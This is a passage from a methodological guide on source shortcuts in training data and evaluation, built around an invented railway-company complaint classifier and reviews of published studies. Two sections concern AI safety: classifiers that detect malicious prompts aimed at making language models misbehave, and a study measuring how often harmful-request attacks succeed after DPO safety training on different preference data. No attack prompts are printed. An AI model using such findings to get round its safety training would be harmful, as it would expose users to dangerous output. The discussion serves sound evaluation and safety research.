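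The dev-test set is also flawed, because all its human texts come from one collection and all its machine texts from another. Any difference between the two collections could therefore raise or lower the score. In addition, some of the machine texts are human texts that a language model polished, and these may be ambiguous cases for a detector.

To attribute the gap to shortcuts, the organisers would have had to retrain without one of the collections and compare results on the same test set. They acknowledge that they did not analyse in detail how the merged collections differ, and propose, as future work, training on one collection and testing on each of the others.

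### Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation

In *leave-one-dataset-out evaluation* (LODO), the engineer trains a model on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each dataset has been the test set. The average score shows how well this way of training works on an unseen source.

The best direct check of LODO comes from medical recordings instead of text. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) used 103,438 heart recordings from five sources. They set one source aside to stand for a new hospital and used the other four to predict a classifier's score there, first by ordinary cross-validation on the pooled recordings and then by leaving out one of the four sources at a time. They then trained on all four, measured the real score on the fifth, and repeated the process for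 each source.

Averaged over the five sources, ordinary cross-validation overestimated ROC-AUC by 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the type of classifier, while LODO was off by at most 0.03. But LODO's estimates for individual sources varied more than cross-validation's for three of the four types, and for one neural network they typically missed by about 0.14. LODO can therefore be right on average but badly wrong about a particular new source. Five sources are also too few to measure the average error precisely.

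LODO never tests the model that the company will use. In the round that leaves out the forum, the model is trained without forum posts, so it can't learn the forum's shortcut. That shortcut can lower the score only in the other rounds, and only if the dataset left out has forum-like texts with different labels. With just the inbox and the forum, LODO trains one model on each and none on both. It becomes useful with more sources, when it can show how much a good score depends on training on the test source.

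### LODO on 18 datasets

Fomin used LODO to test classifiers that detect malicious prompts, which are designed to make a language model misbehave. The 18 datasets contained about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two similar datasets for LODO, leaving 17. Six of these contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could often infer the label by recognising the dataset.

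The language models were not fine-tuned for the task. Fomin ran each prompt through a language model, recorded the network's internal activity at one point, and trained a simple linear classifier on those numbers. The ROC-AUC scores were as follows:

| Language model | Cross-validation | LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.996 | 0.912 |
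| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points, though the rounded scores for the smallest model imply nearly 17. The four models scored almost the same in cross-validation but very differently in leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. The classifier using Llama scored 0.997 on a held-out test set from the same sources, so that test set was no better than cross-validation at revealing the problem. Results for a single dataset could also depend heavily on the language model. When one dataset was left out, the classifier caught 98.9% of that dataset's prompts using Llama and none using the smallest Qwen.

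Part of the gap may come from how Fomin calculated the LODO score. A dataset with only one label has no ROC-AUC, so Fomin pooled the predictions from all the rounds. Each round has a different classifier, so a score of 0.3 from one may mean the same as 0.6 from another. Pooling such scores can lower ROC-AUC even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. Consistent with this, the best cut-off ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another.

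Fomin also checked whether single-label datasets were responsible for the gap. On five datasets with a real mixture of labels, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average under LODO, so Fomin concludes that single-label datasets do not drive the gap. But this calculation seems to have excluded the single-label datasets only from the scoring. If they were still in the training data, the classifiers could have learned shortcuts from them and applied these to the mixed datasets.

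### Looking for features that depend on one dataset

LODO can also suggest which features of the text depend on a particular dataset. Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full linear classifier with its weight after leaving out each dataset:

r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Here w_j is the weight of feature j when the classifier trains on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. The lowest value of w_j^(−i)/w_j across the datasets, r_j, is the feature's *coefficient retention*. Suppose the word "heating" has a weight of 2.0 in a classifier of complaints, and the weight falls to 1.8 without the inbox and 0.2 without the forum. Its retention is 0.1, because almost all of its weight depends on the forum. A negative value means that leaving out one dataset makes the feature count towards the opposite label.

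Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the model's internal activity into a long list of features, most of them zero for any one text. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable pattern. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama, and 22 of 50 for Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, the share ranges from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

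Low retention is a reason to look at a feature, but it doesn't prove that the feature is a shortcut. "Heating" may depend on the forum because only forum users complain about cold trains, in which case the classifier has learned something true about complaints. A feature's weight can also shrink because the classifier gives weight to a similar feature instead. Retention is easy to calculate for a classifier based on word counts, but not for a fully fine-tuned language model, whose features change each time it trains.

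The most important test was to remove the 14 suspected shortcuts. If they caused the gap, removing them should have raised the LODO score, but the average ROC-AUC on datasets with both labels went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying the same information, and explicitly does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

### Seven attempted fixes

Fomin then tried seven changes to the training, six with Llama and the last with Gemma:

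| Change | Effect on LODO score, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise features from which a second classifier can identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the internal activity that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight examples by one over the size of their dataset | −1.0 |
| Weight examples by one over the square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give the categories of malicious prompt equal weight | −0.8 |
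| Balance the labels within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Set 22 suspected shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of the methods came close to closing the gap. The first change helped some datasets and hurt others, and Fomin found no settings that reliably improved the average across seeds. Fomin didn't try every setting for any of the methods.

Of the methods that failed, removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions changed the score by only 0.02 points on average, so the dataset directions also help to detect malicious prompts. Removing them raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34.4 on another. Some overlap between identifying the dataset and detecting malicious prompts is unavoidable, because in 11 of the 17 datasets every prompt has the same label, so anything that identifies such a dataset also predicts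 the label. These results are therefore weak evidence of whether the same methods would work on sources with mixed labels, or on a model that learns new features during fine-tuning.

### When LODO is too kind

LODO overestimates performance on new sources when the datasets resemble each other more than they resemble the test data. If the railway company treated the forum's six boards as six datasets, each round would leave out one board but train on five others whose posts have the same footer and also tend to be complaints. The engineer should leave out all six boards together.

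Fomin found a clear case of this in two of the datasets, which contained similar malicious requests. Leaving them out one at a time gave an accuracy of 71.1%, but leaving out their whole category lowered it to 44.6%. For the other categories, the difference was less than four points.

Duplicates have a similar effect. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, and all of these were harmless prompts. Leaving out one dataset doesn't remove the copies in another, so the classifier may have trained on some of its test prompts. Fomin expects the gap to widen after deduplication.

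### When LODO is too harsh

LODO can also underestimate the final model's performance, because the final model trains on all the datasets and each model in the test trains on all but one. The difference matters most when there are few datasets or when one is much larger than the rest, as in the railway company's case, where leaving out the forum removes three quarters of the data.

Leaving out a dataset also changes the class prior. Suppose the company adds 2,000 machine-written enquiries to the emails and forum posts, so that 64% of all the texts are complaints. If the enquiries are left out for testing, 80% of the training data are complaints, but none of the test set are. If the forum posts are left out instead, 25% of the training data are complaints, compared with 90% of the test set. In both cases, the training data bias the model towards the label that is rare or absent in the test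 set. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes the same effect when researchers leave out single examples or small groups. Removing an example slightly lowers its label's share of the training data, and because models tend to predict close to the average of their training data, their scores fall.

The rounds are also hard to compare when the proportion of each label (the class prior) differs between datasets. *Beyond the Fold* (2026), a study of facial movements in images, recommends taking these differences into account when interpreting results across datasets. One movement was present in 1.1% of one dataset and 64.8% of another. For text, the engineer can report accuracy on each label separately, or ROC-AUC within each dataset that has both labels.

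Finally, a dataset may poorly represent the messages the model will receive. If no customer writes like the machine-written enquiries, the engineer may not care how well a model trained on emails and forum posts handles them. A plain average still gives the round that tests on those enquiries as much weight as any other.

LODO also takes more computing time. With four datasets, six combinations of settings and five seeds, it requires 120 training runs instead of 30. Fomin's linear classifiers took minutes each, but fine-tuning a large model that many times may be impractical. The engineer could choose the settings on a dev set that requires fewer runs and use LODO only on the final choice.

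### A plan for the railway company

With only two main sources, the railway company would learn more from labelling feedback messages than from LODO. Before adding any data, the engineer can fix a dev set of 200 emails, 200 forum complaints and 200 other forum posts, and report accuracy on each group separately. The engineer can use another 200 messages from the feedback page for a few important decisions, such as whether to keep the forum posts, and leave a separate sample untouched until the end. *When Benchmarks Mislead* also recommends checking that accuracy doesn't depend mainly on text length, which is worth doing here because forum posts and emails may differ in length.

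If the model does well on forum complaints but badly on other forum posts and on the feedback page, a source shortcut is a likely cause, and the engineer has a good reason to retrain without the forum data.

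## Removing the source and training again

If the engineer retrains without the forum posts and the score on the feedback page recovers, the posts were lowering the score, but the recovery doesn't show how. The posts may have taught the model a source shortcut, but they may also have bad labels, make complaints seem too common, or make up so much of the training data that the model learns too little from the emails. To separate these explanations, the engineer has to train on a few other mixtures.

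### What to keep the same

The engineer chooses the texts for scoring before building any training set. Under the plan above, they are 200 emails, 200 forum complaints, 200 other forum posts, and 200 messages from the feedback page, half of them complaints. The engineer scores every model on the same texts, because redrawing the dev set for each mixture would bring back the composition trap.

The model, learning rate and other settings also stay the same, but the length of training can't, because three passes over 7,400 texts take about four times as many steps as three passes over 1,800. The engineer can use the same number of passes for every set, then train once more on the smallest set for as many steps as the largest set took, to see whether the difference in steps matters. Choosing checkpoints by dev score can favour a shortcut, so it is simplest to use the last checkpoint of every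 run.

The engineer trains on each training set with the same five seeds. If a training set is a random sample, the seed also determines which texts are in it. The engineer then compares runs that share a seed and averages the five differences.

### Five training sets

After setting the dev texts aside, the engineer has 1,800 emails and 5,600 forum posts left for training. Of the posts, 5,200 are complaints.

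| Training set | Emails | Added texts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails only | 1,800 | None | 1,800 |
| Full mix | 1,800 | 5,600 forum posts, 93% complaints | 7,400 |
| Small mix | 438 | 1,362 forum posts, 93% complaints | 1,800 |
| Balanced mix | 1,800 | 800 forum posts, 50% complaints | 2,600 |
| Call-centre mix | 1,800 | 5,600 call-centre notes, 50% complaints | 7,400 |

Comparing training on the full mix with training on the emails alone shows the total effect of adding the forum data. In that total, the benefit of more data can hide any harm from the source. The small mix, a random sample of the full mix, removes this benefit because it is the same size as the email set. But it contains only a quarter of the emails, so the model may do worse on emails whatever the added source is.

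The balanced mix keeps the forum's style but breaks its link with the label, because half of the emails and half of the posts are complaints. If the feedback score recovers, the link was probably the problem. If it doesn't, the reason may be that the balanced mix is much smaller than the full mix, so the engineer should also cut the full mix to 2,600 texts and compare the two at the same size.

The call-centre mix shows whether any outside source of this size would have lowered test accuracy as much. The call-centre notes need about the same share of complaints as the emails, or the model could learn a new shortcut from them.

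### What a source shortcut would look like

If the model trained on the full mix uses a source shortcut, the results should resemble the invented ones below. Each pair shows the percentage of complaints the model gets right, followed by the percentage of other messages it gets right.

| Training set | Emails | Forum posts | Feedback page | Feedback page overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails only | 79 / 77 | 74 / 72 | 73 / 71 | 72 |
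| Full mix | 80 / 78 | 98 / 38 | 94 / 32 | 63 |
| Small mix | 73 / 71 | 95 / 41 | 91 / 33 | 62 |
| Balanced mix | 80 / 78 | 82 / 81 | 77 / 75 | 76 |
| Call-centre mix | 83 / 81 | 78 / 76 | 78 / 76 | 77 |

When trained on the full mix, the model labels almost everything in the forum's style a complaint, but it labels emails as before. If it had only learned that complaints are common, it would also mislabel more of the emails that aren't complaints. Based on these figures, dev accuracy on a random split of the merged data would rise from about 75% to 89%, while accuracy on the feedback page falls from 72% to 63%.

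The engineer has to allow for chance in both the training runs and the choice of test messages. Suppose the five email-only runs score 72, 71, 74, 70 and 73 on the feedback page, and the full-mix runs with the same seeds score 64, 60, 67, 61 and 63. The average fall is 9 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 points either way, but that interval covers only differences between training runs. The choice of messages adds an uncertainty of six or seven points either way, because at least 60 of the 200 feedback messages would have to change between right and wrong to produce the figures in the table. The scores by label are more convincing, because accuracy on feedback messages that aren't complaints drops by 39 points, far more than chance could explain.

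### When two sources share an artifact

Removing one source at a time can miss a shortcut that the model can learn from either of two sources. Suppose the company had also added posts from a second forum that uses the same software and has an equally high share of complaints. Without the first forum, the model still learns from the second that a post count means a complaint. In this invented example, accuracy on the feedback page is 63% with both forums, 64% after removing either one, and 72% after removing both. Each forum would look harmless if the company only tested removing them one at a time.

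The effects of two sources can also cancel out. If the second forum consisted mostly of thank-you notes, it would supply the counterexamples that the first one lacks. Removing the second forum would then lower the test score, and the engineer might conclude that the second forum was good data and that the first was fine too.

Testing every combination soon requires too many training sets, since five auxiliary sources have 32 combinations. The engineer can instead remove each source in turn, then add each one alone to the emails. With five sources, this takes 12 training sets, including one with all the sources and one with none. In the example above, adding each forum separately would reveal the problem with both. If the source classifier often confuses certain sources, the engineer can also remove them as a group.

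### Keeping one sample for the end

Once the engineer has used the 200 feedback messages to decide which sources to keep, the winning model's score on them is likely to be too high. Suppose all five training sets produce models with a true accuracy of 75%. With 200 messages, each measured score is typically off by about 3 points, and the highest of five independent scores would average about 78.6%. The actual bias is smaller because the models answer the same messages and share many mistakes, but choosing the highest score still pushes the estimate upwards.

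*PSK at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), an entry in a contest to detect polarising posts in 22 languages, has a mild example. It reports a combined system that uses the better of two submissions for each language, chosen after the scores were known. The combined system's average F1 was 0.812, compared with 0.811 for the better submission alone. A combination chosen this way can't score lower than either submission.

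In the COLING 2025 contest on machine-written text, Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues rightly put testing before ablations. They limited the number of submissions during the test phase and released the test labels only afterwards, so that teams could run ablations. The untouched second sample in the railway company's plan serves the same purpose as the contest's test set. If the company changes the model because of its score on that sample, it needs a new sample to test the changed model.

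### A second hospital's X-rays

The clearest large example of this design is the chest X-ray study by Compton and colleagues. Adding a second hospital's images lowered the worst accuracy among the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). The comparisons covered four public collections of 100,000 to 243,000 images each and nine yes-or-no labels such as pneumonia, with three seeds per training set. When the researchers randomly cut the combined data to the size of the first hospital's, the figure rose to 51%, so the extra images had offset some of the harm.

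Compton and colleagues tested whether the networks were using the hospital as a cue by dividing the test images into two groups. Suppose pneumonia is more common at hospital A than at hospital B. A rule that diagnoses pneumonia in everyone at A and no one at B is right about the *shortcut group* (A's patients with pneumonia and B's patients without it) and wrong about the *leftover group* (A's patients without pneumonia and B's patients with it). A network that uses the shortcut should become more accurate on the shortcut group and less accurate on the leftover group, whereas one that has only learned more about pneumonia shouldn't get worse on either. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose on the shortcut group and fell on the leftover group.

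That pattern is better evidence than the 43%. Harm was most common when the disease was rarer at the added hospital, and adding such a hospital can also make a network less likely to diagnose disease in patients from either hospital. The lowest accuracies were already poor, with a median of 0.16 for pneumonia, so many networks were missing most of one group to begin with. But a general drop in diagnoses would affect the shortcut and leftover groups in much the same way, because each contains sick patients from one hospital and healthy patients from the other.

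Compton and colleagues also equalised the disease rates by discarding images, mostly of healthy patients, from the hospital with the lower rate. This raised the lowest accuracy compared with the unbalanced mix in 45 of the 47 harmful cases. In 33 of the 47, it also worked better than training on one hospital alone, while in the other 14 leaving out the second hospital was still better. The gains support the shortcut explanation, though discarding images of healthy patients also makes a network more likely to diagnose disease in general.

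The harm also depended on the disease. Adding a hospital's data nearly always helped networks detect an enlarged heart, but it seldom helped them detect pneumonia and often made them much worse at it. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so recognising the hospital helps a network more during training.

### Mammograms in which every added case is abnormal

A more recent image study, *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026), tested auxiliary sources with only one label. The researchers started with 5,997 breast screening exams from a Canadian province, 149 of them suspicious. They then added abnormal cases from two public collections that contain no normal exams, CMMD (digital images) and CBIS-DDSM (scanned film). They trained a linear classifier on top of a frozen network and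 tested it on the same fifth of the screening exams each time.

| Training data | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Screening exams | 0.737 |
| Screening exams and CMMD | 0.644 |
| Screening exams and CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 |
| Screening exams and both collections | 0.620 |

The test set has only about 30 suspicious exams, so the figures are uncertain. The 95% interval is 0.686 to 0.785 for the first row and 0.550 to 0.684 for the last. All three falls were statistically significant, but the tests treated the four images in each exam as independent, which overstates the certainty. A change in the overall share of abnormal cases can't explain the falls, because each training batch had 20 abnormal images out of 80, whatever the source.

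A second classifier using the same frozen network almost perfectly identified which collection an image came from. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that the added cases pushed the model towards detecting the source instead of the disease.

Another of their results doesn't fit this explanation. They also tested the models on sets that included outside abnormal cases, where recognising the source should have helped a lot. If the model trained with CMMD had ranked every CMMD case above every normal exam, and half the abnormal test images had come from CMMD, its ROC-AUC would have been about 0.82, but it was 0.653. Unless these test sets contained very few outside cases, the model can't have been relying heavily on the source.

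The added cases may instead have lowered the score by leaving fewer useful cases in each batch. Training had only about 100 suspicious screening exams to draw on, but well over a thousand cases from each outside collection. Most of the 20 abnormal images in a batch therefore probably came from outside, and many of those showed obvious disease, whereas abnormalities in screening exams are often subtle. Keeping the number of suspicious screening images in each batch constant would test this. The study is weak evidence that a source shortcut had lowered the test score, though it is good evidence that removing a source can restore it.

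### The choice of comparison source

Another outside source might give a different result from the call-centre mix. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) measured how much the choice of source matters, using intensive-care records from 12 hospitals to predict which patients would die. Each hospital supplied 1,500 training records, so every addition was the same size. Adding Hospital 443's records raised ROC-AUC by 0.08 at one hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at another.

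They also tried to predict which additions would help. For each pair of hospitals, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets of records apart and used its average confidence as a measure of distance. For hospital 199, adding the three nearest hospitals raised ROC-AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding the three furthest lowered it to 0.826. A mixture from all the hospitals left it at 0.842.

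The measure is only a rough guide. Its correlation with the change in ROC-AUC when a model moved from one hospital to another was −0.30, so it explained about 9% of the variation. Adding data from the nearest hospitals also lowered accuracy on hospital 199's worst-served group of patients from 0.750 to 0.500, though Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples were responsible. They attribute the harm from added data to differences between hospitals in general, not specifically to shortcuts. Given these limits, the railway company would do well to try two or three comparison sources if it can.

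### Preference data from several models

The most relevant large experiment on recent language models concerns safety training. Developers often do this training with DPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt. Here the labels are "preferred" and "rejected", and the source is whoever wrote the answer. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the source while keeping the same 10,000 prompts. They trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They gave each model harmful requests and counted how often GPT-4o put the model's answer in the most harmful of five categories.

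In the table, "best" and "worst" are the choices of a reward model, a model trained to score answers. The averages are over the six models.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Average attack success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14% | 1–29% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 22% | 4–39% |
| Preferred in the original human-labelled data | Rejected in the same data | 26% | 4–41% |
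| Best from six models | Worst from six models | 28% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger model's | The model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| Preferred in the original human-labelled data | The model's own | 57% | 31–69% |

Attacks succeeded most often when preferred answers always came from one source and rejected answers from another. A model can do well in that kind of training by learning to sound like GPT-4o, without learning which requests to refuse. When the answers came from a pool of sources, the same source could appear on either side, so it was less predictive of the label.

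Wang and colleagues checked how easily a linear classifier could tell preferred from rejected answers. When GPT-4o had written the preferred answers, the classifier separated the two almost completely. When the model being trained had written both, the classifier's scores for them overlapped. The DPO training loss fell close to zero within a few steps on the GPT-4o pairs, but declined slowly on the model's own pairs. But across all the datasets and models, attack success was lowest when the answers were moderately easy to separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that answers which are very hard to tell apart may not differ enough in safety for the model to learn anything from them.

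The reward model selected the safer of the model's own answers, but nothing ensured that GPT-4o's answer was safer than the one it was paired with. If both answers were polite refusals, the label would contain no information about safety. The pairs from two sources may therefore have failed because of a strong source cue, a weak safety signal, or both.

The researchers also tried to remove three possible cues from the pairs in the last row of the table. In one test, the attack success rate was 51% at first, 49% after they matched the answers' average lengths, 60% after they stripped formatting marks, and 53% after they matched relevance. They conclude that subtler differences are responsible. But they tested the cues one at a time, and a model can combine many weak cues, as the audits of news articles and web pages showed.

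Scores on five benchmarks of general abilities, such as common-sense reasoning, hardly depended on who had written the answers. But those scores came from separate training runs on general prompts, so they don't show that the less safe models were just as capable.

### Text classifiers with and without an outside source

Shared tasks are contests in which teams build systems for the same data and describe what they tried, so they are a good place to look for smaller ablations. In a convincing case, adding a source would raise the dev score and lower the test score, and removing it would bring the test score back up. If only the source changes, the fall and the recovery both come from comparing the same two systems, one trained with the source and one without, but teams often change other things in between.

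The closest case is Nigam and Shaheen (2022), in *Plumeria at SemEval-2022 Task 6*, who entered a contest to detect sarcastic tweets. They fine-tuned BERTweet, a model pretrained on tweets, on 2,080 of the contest's tweets and kept another 1,388 for validation. They then added about 2,500 sarcastic tweets from other collections, followed by non-sarcastic tweets from one of those collections in nine equal steps. These are four of the results in English, with F1 calculated for sarcastic tweets:

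| Training data | Validation F1 | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Contest tweets | 0.566 | 0.484 |
| Contest tweets and outside sarcastic tweets | 0.578 | 0.449 |
| The same, with 725 outside non-sarcastic tweets | 0.587 | 0.514 |
| The same, with 1,305 outside non-sarcastic tweets | 0.572 | 0.487 |

All three signs are present if adding counterexamples counts as a substitute for removing the source. However, the differences are small, and the runs were not repeated with different seeds. On another mixture, test F1 ranged from 0.457 to 0.530 when only the number of epochs changed. Averages across mixtures are a little more reliable. The five mixtures with the fewest outside non-sarcastic tweets and the five with the most both averaged 0.585 on validation data, but on the test set the first group averaged 0.461 and the second 0.495.

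The validation score was a poor guide to the choice of mixture. The version that Nigam and Shaheen submitted, trained with a loss that gave more weight to the rarer label, had their best validation score for BERTweet (0.603) but scored 0.477 on the test set, slightly below the model trained on contest tweets alone. In Arabic, the mixture with only sarcastic outside tweets had the highest validation F1 of ten (0.717) and the lowest test F1 (0.344). With 1,818 non-sarcastic tweets from the same outside collection, validation F1 was almost unchanged at 0.709, but test F1 rose to 0.459. The Arabic results include no model trained only on contest tweets, so they don't show that the outside tweets had lowered the test score.

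Two things besides a source shortcut could explain these results. Each step reduced the share of sarcastic tweets in the training data, which would make a model less likely to label a tweet sarcastic. This helps more on the test set, where 14% of the tweets are sarcastic, than on the validation set, where about a quarter are. Some of the English tweets also came from an earlier release for the same contest. If any of them duplicated validation tweets, they would have raised the validation score but not the test score.

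Other teams in the contest had mixed results with outside data. Abaskohi, Rasouli and colleagues (2022), in *UTNLP at SemEval-2022 Task 6*, added news headlines and tweets labelled by sentiment, found that every extra dataset made results worse, and went back to the contest data. They blame differences in labelling and subject matter, but they give no scores for the comparison. According to *Sarcasm Detection in a Less-Resourced Language* (2024), the most accurate English system, with an F1 of 0.605, used three outside sarcasm datasets. It also combined 15 models, so the outside data may not explain its score.

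An older translation study shows that whether added data seems to help can depend on the quality measure. Helcl and Libovický (2017), in *CUNI System for the WMT17 Multimodal Traslation Task*, trained a system without pretraining to translate image captions from English into German, then added captions from a related task. On the previous year's test set, both METEOR and BLEU improved. On the two new test sets, METEOR fell from 49.2 to 45.7 and from 43.8 to 40.7, but BLEU stayed the same on one set and rose on the other. When they added more text from elsewhere, both measures rose above their original values on all three test sets, although no source had been removed.

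More recent text studies also show only parts of the pattern. *Semi-Synthetic Parallel Data for Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) describes a BERT model that scored English–Hebrew translations. On the test set, its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the correct ones. The researchers then doubled the training data by adding 200,000 English sentences paired with unrelated Hebrew ones, all with a score of 0. The new model struggled to exceed a correlation of 0.2 and gave scores of 0 even to good translations. The test score fell sharply after the researchers added data with only one label, but this may have little to do with style, because half the training examples now had the same score. The researchers then reduced the share of zeros to a third.

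*PSK at SemEval-2026 Task 9* compares different shares of synthetic examples using only dev scores. Average dev F1 rose from 0.812 with no synthetic examples to 0.822 when they made up 30% of the data, then fell slightly to 0.819 at 50%. Without test scores for the same comparison, the synthetic examples could have helped or hurt on the test set.

Outside data often helps. In *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024), a contest on drawing conclusions from clinical trial reports, systems fine-tuned on additional datasets had F1 scores 0.056 higher than the others. But the systems came from different teams and differed in much more than their data. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) made a closer comparison, training models to interpret answers that don't say yes or no directly. Combining two English datasets improved performance by 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points.

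## Ruling out other causes and finding the cue

Suppose retraining has shown that training on the forum posts lowered the accuracy of the railway company's model on the feedback page by nine points. A source shortcut would explain the drop, but so might chance, an overused dev set, a different share of complaints, labels that mean different things, forgetting, or a harder test set. The engineer can tell most of these apart by computing a few extra scores, and should do so before searching the text for a cue.

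### Chance

If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n texts is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% on 1,000 texts, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 points, so the measured accuracy will usually fall within 2.5 points of the true one. If the dev and test sets have 1,000 texts each, the standard error of the gap between them is about 1.8 points, so a three-point gap could easily be due to chance.

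That formula covers only the chance variation in which texts are in the set, and training adds more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models with 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured. By then they had built five more training sets in response to smaller differences.

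They also give a formula for the number of seeds each training set needs:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds, Δ is the true difference between the two training sets, and n is the number of seeds per set that gives a 90% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With their σ of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 seeds per set, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40. In the railway company's invented runs, σ is about 2.2, so five seeds per set are more than enough to detect a nine-point fall, but a two-point fall would take 27. The formula assumes that scores scatter evenly around an average, but the three Greek runs look more like two successes and a failure.

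Smaller models can fail in the same way. *Persuasion Index* (2026) describes RoBERTa models fine-tuned with ten seeds on each of several datasets. On one dataset, accuracy averaged 0.697 with a standard deviation of 0.139. In one run, the model correctly identified no positive examples.

### When seed variation is a symptom

Variation between seeds can also be a sign that some runs learned a shortcut and others didn't. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MultiNLI. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MultiNLI's own validation data. Their scores varied far more on HANS, which tests for the word-overlap rule, and on most of the other tests for particular weaknesses.

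Validation accuracy barely predicted which models would do well on HANS, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.27). The correlation was higher for texts with spelling mistakes, at 0.40 to 0.43. The pretraining seed mattered as well as the fine-tuning seed, so an engineer who always starts from the same downloaded model sees only part of the variation.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two cases. If a model can fit the training data better by using a misleading cue, every run should learn that cue. If several rules fit the data equally well, the rule the model learns may depend on the seed. The railway company's data would be an example of the second case if every forum post were a complaint.

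Suppose five runs on the full mix have nearly equal dev scores but get 72%, 56%, 71%, 55% and 70% on the feedback page. The 65% average would hide the gap between the two bad runs and the other three, so the engineer should look at each run's accuracy on each label. If the two bad runs label nearly every thank-you note a complaint and the other three don't, the shortcut is probably real but the model doesn't always learn it.

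### A dev set that has guided too many choices

Picking the highest dev score overstates accuracy, and the overstatement grows with the number of comparisons. In a worked example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), the winner of 50 comparisons scored 92.0% on the 200 cases used to choose it and 86.0% on 200 untouched ones. Luck could produce nearly all of this 6-point gap. At 86% accuracy, the standard error on 200 cases is about 2.5 points, so the highest of 50 independent scores would on average be about 5.5 points too high.

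Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the bias from choosing settings on the test data by training 36,000 models, some on images and some on text. In each round they tried 30 random settings and compared the one that did best on validation data with the one that did best on test data. For eight language models fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, choosing on the test data raised the test score by at most 1.13 times the standard deviation between rounds and hardly changed the ranking of the models.

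To check whether the dev set was overused, the engineer can label a fresh dev sample from the same sources. A gain that came from picking a model that scored well by luck will mostly disappear on the new texts, while a gain from a source shortcut will remain, because most of the new forum posts will also be complaints. Overuse of the dev set also probably doesn't explain a large fall in test accuracy, since the usual harm from picking a model by luck is that a better one gets passed over.

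### A reversal that nobody has traced

An entry in GermEval 2026, a contest to detect harmful German tweets, shows how hard it can be to explain a reversal afterwards. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes six submissions on four subtasks, each a group of fine-tuned models that vote. Over the 24 pairs of scores, the internal cross-validation estimate correlated at 0.95 with the hidden test score.

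That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it mostly reflects that some subtasks are easier than others. All the test scores for calls to action were above 88, and all those for violence were below 55. Within single subtasks, their scores give correlations of about 0.90 for defamation, 0.26 for attacks on the democratic order, −0.15 for calls to action and −0.61 for violence. These are the violence scores, in macro-F1:

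| Submission | Internal estimate | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6 | 53.4 |
| 2 | 57.2 | 54.8 |
| 3 | 54.6 | 51.6 |
| 4 | 61.7 | 50.4 |
| 5 | 63.7 | 51.1 |
| 6 | 66.3 | 51.1 |

Steigerwald and colleagues report that the submissions with the highest internal scores improved on rare classes in cross-validation but got worse on them in the hidden test. They did not trace the reversal to a source, and they trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the scores vary by seed.

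Chance is a plausible explanation. With only six data points, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.81 to be statistically significant. Macro-F1 also gives each of the six classes equal weight, and the training data include only 27 tweets that glorify violence. If the test set has the same proportions, it contains about seven such tweets, and classifying just one of them differently could change the score by a point or two.

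A source shortcut is possible in principle, because the team added machine-written tweets for the rare classes only. But the tweets used for the internal estimate were all written by people, so learning the style of the machine-written ones could not have raised that estimate. The internal estimates for submissions 4 to 6 may instead be too high because each submission included models trained only on the rare classes. The team found elsewhere that such models can label too many tweets as harmful.

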